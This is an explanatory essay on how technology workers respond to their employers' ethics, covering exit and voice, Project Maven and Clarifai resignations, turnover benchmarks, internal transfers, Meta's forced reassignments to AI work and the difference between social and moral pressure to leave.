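# Why technology workers leave or change roles over their employer's ethics, and whether it drives attrition

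## What leaving over ethics means and why it is hard to count

Some technology workers leave their employer, change teams or turn down a job because they think the company does harm. Others feel pressure from friends, family or colleagues who think so. Many more people object than leave. In the spring of 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees signed an internal petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, and about a dozen resigned in protest, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018).

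Neither number measures how many people Google lost over the contract. Some signers may have moved to other projects or left later without giving a reason, and some of the dozen may already have been planning to leave.

### Terms

Attrition, or turnover, is the share of a company's staff who leave in a given period, usually a year, including those it dismisses or lays off. A voluntary departure is one the worker chooses. An ethical departure is a voluntary one that would not have happened without the worker's objection to what the employer does.

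A person leaves over ethics if they would have stayed without the ethical objection, even if it was not their main reason for leaving. Suppose an engineer dislikes her company's military contract and accepts a better-paid job elsewhere. She left over ethics if she would have turned down the job had there been no contract, but not if she would have taken it anyway.

An internal transfer, a move to another team or project within the same company, can end a worker's part in the disputed work without changing attrition. A company's talent pool is the people it employs and those who would accept a job there, measured by both number and skill. The pool can shrink without affecting attrition, for example when a graduate ignores a recruiter's message. A departure counts toward attrition even if the company quickly hires an equally good replacement and so loses little.

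### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation they are unhappy with. Exit means leaving it, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change it. At a technology company, this can be anything from a question at a staff meeting to a petition or a walkout.

Loyalty, in this framework, is an attachment that delays exit. Loyal employees give the company time to correct itself and often believe their own efforts might help, so they stay and complain when less attached colleagues would already have left. Their complaints carry weight partly because they could still leave. Hirschman also warned that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics.

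Writing about Hirschman, the journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) uses the example of a restaurant to show that exit tells an organisation less than voice does. If a diner complains that the hamburger is overcooked, the owner knows what the problem is, but if the diner simply never comes back, the owner has to guess whether the hamburger was the reason. Lowenstein adds that someone who exits can't use voice later, whereas someone who has tried voice can still leave. That is a little too strong for employees, since some publish their reasons when they resign and keep criticising the company from outside. However, they lose access to internal meetings and documents, and with it most of their chance to change a particular decision.

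Hirschman originally treated exit as generally no burden unless loyalty was present, and voice as a burden because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay he concluded that he had underrated voice, which can be a benefit in itself to the person who uses it. For an employee, exit is often the greater burden. Resigning means giving up a salary, while signing a petition takes a few minutes and may feel worth doing whatever the company decides. We would therefore expect far more signatures than resignations even if most signers objected strongly.

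### Four motives that reports run together

Workers leave in protest for at least four reasons, including conscience, and these call for different responses from an employer. News coverage tends to attribute such departures to conscience.

Personal conviction is clearest when a worker asks for a change, gets a definite refusal and leaves. Liz O'Sullivan worked at Clarifai, a New York AI company that also had a part in Project Maven. In January 2019 she wrote to its chief executive on behalf of a group of employees, asking whether the technology would go into weapons and seeking a set of ethical commitments. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reported that he later told a meeting Clarifai would probably supply technology for autonomous weapons, and that she quit the next day. O'Sullivan faced a moral cost, which a worker bears when they go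 against their own values by taking part in work they think harmful, even if nobody else knows about it.

Other people's disapproval can make a job unpleasant. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with a contract may still tire of defending it to friends. This social pressure is hard to separate from a person's own moral objections. O'Sullivan realised where Clarifai's tools might lead only after several conversations with friends and colleagues, who seem to have supplied arguments and perhaps some pressure as well. One of the Google leavers told Gizmodo that they realised they could no longer recommend the company to anyone and then wondered why they were still there, which might reflect conviction, embarrassment or both. Separating the two motives takes a test that varies one and holds the other fixed.

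People who leave because they fear for their careers can write the same resignation letter as people who object to their employer's ethics. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026), which covered 289 high-tech companies, describes a tendency for employees to leave after a round of layoffs because they worry about the next one. A scandal could plausibly prompt similar departures if staff expect the company's troubles to shrink their bonuses or damage their CVs.

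Another motive is unfair treatment at work. Some technology workers told Maldonado that they had seen or experienced retaliation after they or others spoke out. This motive does not fit neatly within the definition of an ethical departure. If a worker protests against a contract, receives a bad review for it and resigns, the departure counts because the worker would not have left without the original objection. But the company might have kept that worker by treating them decently, even if it kept the contract.

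### Why the count is uncertain

Even the dozen at Google had mixed reasons. Gizmodo reported that some objected specifically to using AI in drone warfare, while others had broader worries about Google's political decisions and its users' trust. Several said executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its trouble with internal diversity concerns also played a part. It is unknown how many of them would have stayed if Google had dropped Maven and changed nothing else.

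The figure of about a dozen Google resignations over Maven comes from a single count, by Gizmodo. Fortune (2018) also reported it, but cited Gizmodo. Gizmodo had spoken to several of the people who left and learned from other sources about an internal document that collected their accounts. A count made this way would miss anyone who left over Maven without telling anybody.

Better numbers would have to come from employers, and companies do not usually publish the reasons people give for leaving. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which draws on reports from businesses and government agencies, does not record motives. It sorts separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements, deaths and transfers to another location of the same firm. It does not count a move to another team in the same building as a separation.

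Internal moves are common. PwC's *Stable Workforce, Shifting World* (2026), a benchmarking report covering over 450 organisations, puts the internal mobility rate in US technology at 16.5% for 2025. Workers who change projects over ethics without saying so are hard to tell apart from colleagues who moved for a promotion or a shorter commute.

Employers can report only the reasons for leaving that they know about. Companies in the Israel Innovation Authority's survey attributed resignations mainly to jobs elsewhere and to personal circumstances. Both descriptions would fit someone who looked for another job because of an ethical objection but did not mention it. People who need a reference, or who may want to work with the same managers again, have good reason not to mention an objection. The opposite error also happens. Someone who left over pay or a quarrel may later say, and sincerely believe,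 that they left on principle. Nobody has a good estimate of how large either error is.

Resignations and firings can also be hard to tell apart. A manager can let an employee resign instead of being fired, and the employer's records will then show a quit. Journalists can also mistakenly report a firing as a resignation when a protester and the employer disagree about who ended the job.

Publicity distorts the picture further because quiet exits go unnoticed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for resignation posts by three researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Each post recorded one departure. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million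 in its first 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic that September, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres by the time Coxon wrote, and to popular posts attracting still more attention once they pass some threshold.

After several departures from AI companies in one week of February 2026, media reports described a wave. Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told Sky News that the wave was partly "illusory" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*). He argued that AI had become a bigger subject, so each walkout was more newsworthy and observers noticed more clusters. But he said heated debate about AI, inside and outside companies, might also be raising the true rate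 at which concerned employees leave. Manthorpe found that the departures had little in common. Counting headlines cannot show how much of the rise comes from more exits and how much from more reporting.

### Ordinary turnover

Whether someone left over ethics depends partly on whether they would have left anyway. Nobody can observe this for an individual, because each person either leaves or stays. For a group, the normal rate of leaving gives a starting point for estimating how many would have left anyway.

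At the median US technology organisation, 9.9% of staff chose to leave in 2025, according to PwC, compared with 13.0% across all industries. These voluntary separation rates exclude layoffs and dismissals. The technology figure is the most suitable benchmark for the technology companies in these disputes, but it is only a rough one for the largest of them because rates vary with organisation size. Across all industries, PwC found a rate of 8.1% at organisations with 1,000 to 2,000 staff and 14.6% at those with 25,000 to 50,000.

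At a rate of 9.9%, about 400 of the nearly 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition would have left Google within a year for any reason. This is a rough estimate, because the rate is from 2025 and may not fit Google in 2018. A few dozen people who quit over ethics without saying so could easily go unnoticed among 400 ordinary departures. Counting every signer who later left as a protest resignation would also be wrong.

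Other sources give figures in the same region:

- Mercer's *How much turnover is too much?* (2025), based on 2,617 US organisations, found average voluntary turnover of 13.0%, excluding retirees, volunteers and contractors. Among white-collar professionals in all industries it was 9.9%.
- In Israel 4.3% of high-tech employees resigned in the first half of 2026, according to the Israel Innovation Authority, or about 8.6% a year if the pace holds.
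- The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a higher number for the American information sector, where quits averaged 1.3% a month in 2025 and came to 437,000 over the year, about 15% of the workforce. That sector takes in film, broadcasting and publishing as well as technology.

The normal quit rate changes over time. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the monthly rate in the information sector fell from 1.9% in May 2022 to 1.1% four years later, as workers lost confidence that they could find something better. Over a full year, those rates amount to roughly 23% and 13% of staff. A company whose conduct became a scandal in 2023 could therefore have lost people over it even if its overall turnover fell in the following years.

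### Difference-in-differences

Researchers account for a moving baseline with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected companies with the change at similar unaffected ones over the same period. In a hypothetical example, two companies have 10,000 staff each. Company A's military contract becomes public at the end of the first year, and Company B has no such contract.

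| Voluntary departures | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Company B | 9% | 11% | +2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1 point |

Turnover at Company A rose by 3 points, or 300 people, after the contract was revealed. Turnover also rose at Company B, which had no such contract, so 2 of the 3 points probably reflect a better job market. The remaining point, or 100 people, is the estimated effect of the revelation, a third of the estimate based on Company A alone.

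The estimate depends on the assumption that A's turnover would have risen by the same 2 points as B's if the contract had stayed secret. Researchers can check whether turnover at the two companies moved together in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. The assumption would be wrong if A froze pay in the same month. It would also be wrong if unease about the contract spread to B's staff, because B's turnover would then rise for the same reason as A's and the method would understate the effect.

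If every worker decided independently whether to leave, chance alone would also give that 1-point estimate a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Data from these two companies therefore could not show that the contract had any effect, which is one reason to pool data from many companies and years. A dozen resignations from a staff of 10,000 come to 0.12 of a point, which is too small for a comparison like this one to detect.

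The method also does not show why people left. The 100 extra leavers at Company A might include some who could not accept the contract, some whose friends could not accept it, and some who expected the share price to fall.

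## How an objection becomes a transfer, a resignation or silence

A worker who leaves over ethics has typically noticed a harm, judged how far they shared responsibility for it, raised it with somebody and seen how the company responded. They then chose between dropping the matter, refusing the task, changing teams and leaving. Many objections end at one of the earlier steps, where neither the employer nor a researcher is likely to hear of them.

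Much of what we know about these steps comes from Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did about it. They did not define ethics, so respondents could raise anything from a faulty calculation to the existence of their industry. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses; 21 respondents also gave interviews, averaging 41 minutes. Half the survey respondents had been coding for 15 years or more, and most lived in North America or Europe.

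The researchers advertised for participants on Twitter, on programming forums, at a developer meetup and on the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the blog post, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), Widder told engineers that they could find another job with little or no loss of pay if nobody met their concerns, and then invited them to take a survey. People who had never had a concern had little reason to reply, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of engineers object to their work. We can also learn little from them about the companies in the news, because only one interviewee worked at a Big Tech company at the time, and he described no concerns there. Most of the others were contractors, or wrote software for business customers or for employers outside the technology industry.

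### From a bug to the whole business

Seventeen respondents raised military use, the most common concern. Five had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones, and others on training simulations, logistics or a tool for finding faults in jet engines. Most worried that their work would injure or kill people, though several objected to the armed forces that used it. Privacy came next with 14 respondents, then advertising with 13 and the surveillance of workers or citizens with 11. Fewer named environmental damage, lost jobs and inequality.

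Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business the engineers were questioning. Engineers found the broadest concerns hardest to resolve, as these four cases from the interviews show.

| What the engineer objected to | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake |
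| A feature | Rounding of map coordinates that would have denied some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened dismissal and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was for government surveillance | The engineer saw no way to change it and put less work in |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it was not a concern anyone could raise |

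A manager can approve a bug fix because customers want working software too, but hardly anyone at a payday lender can agree to stop payday lending. The engineer at the payday lender said that raising his objection would amount to telling the founders to shut down or lose him, and he expected them to let him go. A company's internal complaint records therefore probably understate how many of its staff object to the business as a whole.

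### Noticing a harm

*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, 60% of whom worked at companies with more than 1,000 staff. Of the sample, 78% agreed that technology products can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties and fair elections. About half of those, or roughly 39% of the whole sample, saw unintended harm in their own company's products. Over half of the sample had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. The sample was not random, and the researchers treat the figures as exploratory.

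Harm is harder to notice in the task at hand. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. Many developers work on one component and may know little about the customer. The telecoms engineer in the table inferred the software's probable use from what the device did and who was buying it.

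Generative AI adds a difficulty because product teams often build on models that another company trained. Product managers set a product's priorities and coordinate the engineers and designers who build it. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada, about using generative AI responsibly. Of those surveyed, 77% said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a problem for them or their team. One interviewee complained that they couldn't tell what biases or values had gone into the models they used.

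Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company circulated the call for interviewees on the understanding that it would not see the data. The study is about using AI responsibly, which is a narrower subject than objecting to an employer, but its findings are relevant here because an engineer with an objection would often take it to a product manager.

### Judging one's own share in it

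Someone who sees a harm may still think that dealing with it is another person's job. Some of the product managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that other teams had already checked whether an AI tool was acceptable. Earlier research, including the engineers' study, had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead. The managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that executives had set. If engineers think product managers decide and product managers think executives decide, employees can pass an objection far up the company without reaching anyone who feels responsible for it.

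Distance from the harm also matters, because it is easier to feel responsible for a targeting system than for a platform with many other uses. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues had helped build a general computing platform that their company used in defence contracts, and did not know whether it was contributing to the deaths of civilians.

Workers may also reason that if they refuse, someone else will write the same code. If they are right, refusing prevents no harm, but it still spares them the moral burden of taking part. Two engineers who agree about a product can therefore make different decisions. An engineer who mainly wants to prevent the harm has good reason to leave only if leaving would slow the project or change someone's mind, while one who mainly wants no part in it has reason to leave even if the company replaces them immediately.

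### Raising it and reading the answer

Several engineers described confronting a manager or client as terrifying. Hostile or hierarchical management made it harder to object, but some respondents also found it difficult because they liked their boss. One interviewee said that working remotely had helped, since he had less of a bond with his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Product managers have a further reason to keep quiet. One told Smith and colleagues that promotion depends heavily on releasing products, so delaying a release for an ethical review can set back a manager's career. In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly.

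Support from leaders seems to help. Where respondents reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that they had adopted each of eight practices, such as auditing AI tools and testing them for bias, were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high. Where there was a formal policy on generative AI, the odds of adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave, were about 14 times as high. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, those odds would mean that about 42% of people with one did, or about eight times the share. The figures are self-reported, and companies that care about safety may both write policies and run tests, so the policy itself may explain only part of the difference.

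Many people who speak up present their objection as a business problem. One machine-learning researcher was uneasy about facial identification, which picks out who is in a picture. He argued that his team was too short-staffed for this harder task and persuaded his managers to build facial verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that specialist ethics staff similarly presented their proposals to product managers as improvements in quality. The tactic can work, but the company may then record an ethical objection as a staffing problem.

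An engineer working on a workplace app objected to a feature that would track employees' locations at all times, often on their personal phones. He suggested switching the tracking off whenever someone left the site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, then turned the idea down as too much work. The engineer eventually resigned. When a manager agrees with an objection but doesn't act on it, the worker may wait longer than after a flat refusal, because there is still some hope that the company will act later.

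Some managers respond to objections with threats. A director told one worker on an aid project that the contract ruled out dismissal but that the worker's career in the sector was more or less over. Interviewees also described anxiety and depression after their objections failed. One of them, who had quit several jobs over ethics, said he now tried not to get too involved in a new workplace so that it would be easier to leave. In Hirschman's terms, he had less loyalty to delay his exit, so a later employer might lose him sooner because of what an earlier one did.

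### Dropping it, slowing down or refusing

Most developers expect they would go along with a troubling request. Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers what they would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Of the respondents, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Over half of those at social media companies said they would do it without significant objection. The researchers suggest that people comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway, but their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

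The question was hypothetical, and people may behave better or worse in an actual dispute than they predict. The 26% also combines objecting with refusing, which are very different responses. A developer might object by escalating the issue, hear that the feature is legal and then build it.

Some engineers refuse without saying so. One respondent to Widder and colleagues was told to build a system for getting past spam filters and deliberately made a poor one. Another pretended to finish a task. Their managers would have seen weak performance and might never have suspected an objection.

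Open refusal sometimes works. An engineer on hospital software refused to do a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Interviewees thought the success of such ultimatums depended on how much the company needed the person, and that a group would have more success than an individual.

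Resignation usually came last, after a manager had rejected a fix or answered a complaint with a threat. Other engineers acted before they were hired, by ignoring an advertisement, dropping out of interviews or rejecting an offer, which many found easier than quitting. One engineer who wanted to stop building war simulations struggled to change fields because his experience appealed most to other companies doing the same work.

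### Changing team

A transfer lets a worker leave a project while staying with the employer. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Rob Howard, a software developer who runs an AI education company, said that many organisations will reassign someone who does not want to work on a project. He recommended talking privately with a manager. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, suggested first finding colleagues with the same doubts, to avoid looking like a complainer.

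Only a few of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues had asked for reassignment. Reassignment is usually possible only at an organisation with several products or clients, and respondents felt they needed seniority to ask. One who was reassigned credited his rank and the many other projects available. Most interviewees were contractors or worked outside the big technology companies, so transfers may well be more common at a company like Google than in this sample.

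Some engineers also have a formal right to decline a project. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use. Under such a policy, an engineer does not have to convince a manager that the project is wrong or that the objection is sincere. This may especially help junior staff, who would otherwise lack the standing to ask. However, the policy does not guarantee that managers will treat people who decline fairly, and it covers only the uses that the company thought to list.

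Workers can also transfer informally, by applying for a vacancy elsewhere in the company and giving another reason for wanting it. This avoids an argument, but the company learns nothing about the objection.

As Howard pointed out, a transfer doesn't help a worker who objects to the company's whole business. It also may not help much when projects share technology, because an engineer who leaves a military project for the team that runs the company's computing platform may still be supporting the military project.

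### Meta's "draft"

Companies can also use transfers to put people on work they would not have chosen. In April 2026, Meta began telling selected engineers that it was moving them to Applied AI Engineering, a unit created the month before, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). In May, days before a round of layoffs, Meta announced in an internal memo that it would move 7,000 workers to AI-related jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

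For most of Meta's history, engineers had chosen their own teams. The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* reported that the new unit had about 6,500 people and that the transfers were mandatory. Staff called the process "the draft" and themselves draftees. Many had to label data or write coding puzzles that Meta's models could not yet solve.

A former employee told the BBC that people could not say no, or had to quit if they did, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Meta had softened its approach before that interview came out in August. In a June memo, about six weeks after the main round of transfers, it promised to "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which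 draws on internal documents, attributes the failure of the wider overhaul to an employee rebellion and disappointing technology.

The draftees' complaints were only partly ethical. The former employee said teams were trying to replicate humans doing jobs, which some people would object to on principle. Others seem mainly to have found the work tedious or beneath their skills. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a senior engineer who did not want to do data labelling, started interviewing and told a manager they were resigning for a lower-paid job at Google. Accepting less pay suggests the engineer felt strongly, but leaving to avoid data labelling would not count as leaving over ethics.

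Still, the episode illustrates how a worker who objects to a project and can't change teams has to choose between doing it and leaving the company. Forced reassignment should produce more resignations and more reluctant compliance, especially during layoffs, when refusing looks riskier. The former employee's account fits this, but it is one person's description, and nobody has published a count of the reassigned workers who quit because they could not refuse.

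### Why transfers rarely appear in data

Attrition figures don't include transfers. Employers record them, but usually as a change of team or job title, without the reason.

Moves made over ethics are also hard to detect in a company's internal transfer figures, because ordinary moves far outnumber them. PwC found an internal move rate of 16.5% a year in US technology, which would mean about 1,650 moves a year at a company of 10,000 people. If 100 of those were made over objections to a contract, they would be about 6% of the total, and a reorganisation or hiring freeze could easily change the total by more than that.

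Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 200 of them work on a disputed project, and 40 of those want to leave it. Thirty move to another team, four resign, and six stay because they can do neither. The project loses 34 people, or 17% of its staff, but the four resignations add only 0.04 percentage points to the company's attrition rate. A journalist who counted only resignations would miss 36 of the 40 objectors.

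Some of the 30 people who transferred would have stayed on the project if no other team had wanted them, so not every transfer prevented a resignation. Others may leave the company a year later, when few people would connect the departure with the project.

A better measure would compare departure rates from the disputed project with those from similar projects at the same company, before and after the dispute began. This difference-in-differences method requires personnel records that outsiders rarely see. More generally, *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) describes AI developers' role in keeping their own industry responsible as underexplored.

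### Whether a transfer changes the project

The usual complaint about transfers is that they relieve the worker while the project continues. An engineer who had transferred told Widder and colleagues, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." The company keeps an experienced employee and replaces them on the project with someone who minds the work less. Each transfer leaves fewer people on the project who are likely to object to its later work. If senior staff find it easier to get reassigned, the work may fall to junior colleagues who feel unable to refuse.

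Defenders of transfers reply that a project can run short of people who know how to do the work. Most of the evidence for this concerns resignations, but a transfer also takes skilled people off a project. One engineer who left a project had been the only person on it with serious software skills and doubted that the others could get it running. A contractor heard after resigning that the client had cancelled the work, and thought losing someone midway had made the consulting firm look incapable. Researchers have found that losing a few crucial developers often puts an open-source software project in serious danger, though volunteers maintain many of these projects.

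Other projects continued after people refused to work on them or left. One respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else and wondered whether it would have been better to accept the job and do it badly. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration enforcement, yet the contract continued. People who left may also overstate the effect of their departure because they want to believe it made a difference.

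The outcome probably depends on how many people can do the work and how many of them refuse. A small team with one expert is much more vulnerable than a company that can hire quickly or, as Meta did, move thousands of engineers by memo. Still, Meta's retreat suggests there are limits to how long a company can keep people on work they dislike. To leave a large project short of staff, objectors would need most of the qualified people to stay away from it, which is hard to achieve through separate private requests.

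A project also loses less when an engineer transfers than when one resigns, because an engineer who transfers can still answer questions about the old code or help in an emergency. But that engineer can still read internal documents, question executives at staff meetings and encourage colleagues to refuse the same work.

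## Pressure from friends, family and colleagues

An engineer who objects to a project can sometimes resolve this by changing teams. If her friends object, changing teams may not help, because they think of her as working for the company and have probably never heard of the project. When friends, family, colleagues or the public disapprove of an employer, their disapproval can push people out of jobs they would happily have kept. Other people's opinions can also keep workers in jobs they have doubts about, especially when the people they most respect work at the same company.

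### How disapproval reaches a decision

A partner or parent may ask the worker to quit. Even without such a request, the worker may start to dread being asked where they work. The Conference Board's *Why a Corporate Scandal Will Follow You Even If You Weren’t Involved* (2015) describes managers at an unnamed company whose executives faced charges after millions of dollars went missing. Many told the consultant running their training course that they were embarrassed to work there. Others feared that the scandal had tainted all the company's leaders, and said customers and suppliers already treated them differently.

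Some workers care little about what their friends think but worry about how their next employer will view their CV. People also learn from those around them what counts as a normal job. An engineer may often have to justify AI work to friends who are illustrators, but may go years without having to do so if all their friends work at AI companies.

Pressure from friends, family or colleagues could set off a decision to leave. Researchers on staff turnover use the word "shock" for a jarring event that makes someone start thinking about quitting. Holtom and Inderrieden cite a study across several industries in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, came immediately before more than 60% of voluntary departures. A newspaper story or an argument with a sibling could be a shock, but so could an unexpected job offer, so the figure does not measure how often disapproval is the trigger.

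### Normative forces and moral forces

*Eight Motivational Forces and Voluntary Turnover* (Maertz and Griffeth, 2004) sorts people's reasons for staying or quitting into eight "forces", most of which can lead someone either to stay or to quit. The definitions below follow *Profiles in Quitting* (Maertz and Campion, 2004), which uses the same eight. The examples are hypothetical.

| Force | What it consists of | How it might arise over an employer's conduct |
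|---|---|---|
| Affective | Present feelings about the organisation | Anger at news of a contract |
| Contractual | Obligations to the company, or promises it has broken | The company drops a pledge about how it will use its technology |
| Constituent | Ties to managers, colleagues or teams | Loyalty to a team that shares the objection |
| Alternative | The other jobs the worker believes they could get | An offer from a competitor without the contract |
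| Calculative | The chance of achieving one's goals and values by staying | A researcher stops expecting to do useful safety work there |
| Normative | What family and friends outside the company expect | A partner asks the worker to quit |
| Behavioural | Costs of leaving that past choices have built up | Years of training that only this employer values |
| Moral | Values about quitting itself | A belief that it is wrong to abandon a job |

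The "moral" force concerns whether someone thinks changing jobs is fickle or healthy, not whether the employer does harm. An engineer who thinks her company's product kills people could appear in this scheme under affective forces if she is angry, contractual forces if she feels deceived, or calculative forces if she no longer sees a way to do good there.

*Extending the 8 Forces Framework of Attachment and Voluntary Turnover* (Maertz, Boyar and Pearson, 2012) reports that Maertz and Griffeth found support for every force as a predictor of quitting except the moral ones. Nobody had asked about the employer's ethics, however, so this finding doesn't show that ethics has little to do with turnover. Maertz and Campion, who surveyed 159 people about the last job they had quit, had to drop their moral questions because the answers were too inconsistent with one another. The scale had a reliability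 of 0.42, while most of their others were above 0.70.

The evidence on normative forces is better, though it also comes from questions about matters other than an employer's conduct. Maertz and Campion asked whether people had felt pressure to find a job closer to family or had wanted to move somewhere better for their family. Maertz and colleagues surveyed 434 workers at a furniture factory and 175 at a poultry plant, using statements such as "A friend at another organization wants me to go work with him/her". In both places, the expectations of family and of friends were associated with an intention to quit. Relatives who dislike an employer's conduct would presumably also have some influence, but these studies didn't measure how much.

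Family pressure can work against a worker's own wishes. *Reviewing employee turnover* uses the terms "reluctant leavers" and "reluctant stayers" for people whose choice is at least partly under someone else's control. An engineer who likes her job at a defence company but resigns because her family objects to it is a reluctant leaver. Her resignation adds to attrition but would not count as an ethical departure, since she had no objection herself. A colleague who does object, but whose family depends on his salary, may be a reluctant stayer.

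### Stigma and "dirty work"

Sociologists and management researchers have studied disapproval of people's jobs for decades under the name "dirty work". *Contextualizing Dirty Work* defines it as work that carries a stigma because of a physical, social or moral taint, such as contact with garbage, a servile relationship to clients or a reputation for deceit. Dirty work can be prestigious, as it is for lobbyists and defence attorneys, but the taint reduces that prestige.

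Ashforth and Kreiner, in *How can you do it?* (1999), tried to explain why research had found that such workers tend to think well of themselves. They argued that stigma encourages a strong culture within the occupation or workgroup, which gives members several defences. Members can reframe the work by giving it a better purpose, recalibrate it by changing the standard for judging it, or refocus on the parts that carry no stigma. They can also compare themselves with carefully chosen others and give less weight to what outsiders think. At an AI company, workers might reframe their work by saying that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be people who worry about the risks, an argument that could be both a defence mechanism and true.

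Moral taint seems to be the hardest kind to dismiss. *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work* argues that people tend to see physically or socially tainted jobs as more necessary than evil, and morally tainted ones as more evil than necessary. Workers in morally tainted jobs therefore rely more on one another as "social buffers" against outside opinion. For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatised occupations and found that they also used social buffers, as well as shared beliefs about the value of the work and direct confrontation with critics.

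If this is right, public criticism could bring a company's staff closer together and make them less likely to leave. But software engineers can escape the stigma more easily than most people who do dirty work, because they can write similar code for a company with a better reputation. A prison officer, for example, generally has to give up the occupation. We should therefore expect engineers to leave more readily than the dirty-work research suggests, at least while other companies are hiring.

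### Telling social cost from moral cost

Workers' moral discomfort with their work does not depend on the people around them. If they do the same work among different people, the social pressure on them should change but their moral discomfort should not.

Dana, a hypothetical engineer, writes face-matching software for a small company. She has known since she joined that police use it to identify people at protests. We can measure how much this bothers her by the largest pay cut she would accept to change jobs. The table compares her with one colleague who minds only what other people think and another who minds only the work.

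| Situation | Colleague with only a social cost | Colleague with only a moral cost | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends have never heard of the company; a similar job on harmless software is available | $0 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| A newspaper exposes the police contract; the same harmless job is available | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| After the exposé, a well-regarded firm offers the same work for the same police | $20,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

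While the company is obscure, Dana has no social cost, so the $5,000 she would give up for the harmless job is her moral cost. The newspaper story is a reputation shock, a sudden public revelation that lowers the company's standing without changing the work. It raises the amount by $15,000, which is her social cost. She would also take a $15,000 pay cut to join the well-regarded firm, which would relieve her of the embarrassment but not of the work, so the two estimates of her social cost agree. After the story, all three engineers would give up the same amount for the harmless job, and a survey taken that week would show no difference between them.

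News coverage often tells employees something they didn't know, which can strengthen their own moral objections as well as the pressure from people around them. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook employees may have faced awkward questions from friends, but many probably also learned for the first time how a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users. Either could have caused any increase in resignations. The news test would be cleanest if it looked only at employees who already knew the facts, such as the team that did the work.

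A move to a firm that is both better regarded and better behaved also does not show whether someone left out of embarrassment or to avoid taking part in misconduct. After regulators penalised large US companies, leavers tended to go to firms in the same industry with cleaner records, according to Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*. Either motive would explain this pattern, and only a move to a better-regarded firm that does the same harmful work would distinguish them.

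Someone at a little-known company may feel social pressure even before anyone disapproves, because they dread their friends finding out what the company does.

A deeper difficulty is that social pressure can turn into conviction, as it may have done for Liz O'Sullivan before she left Clarifai. If friends persuade a worker that a product is harmful, the worker will still object after moving to a town where nobody has heard of the company. The tests would correctly classify this objection as moral, even though it began with other people.

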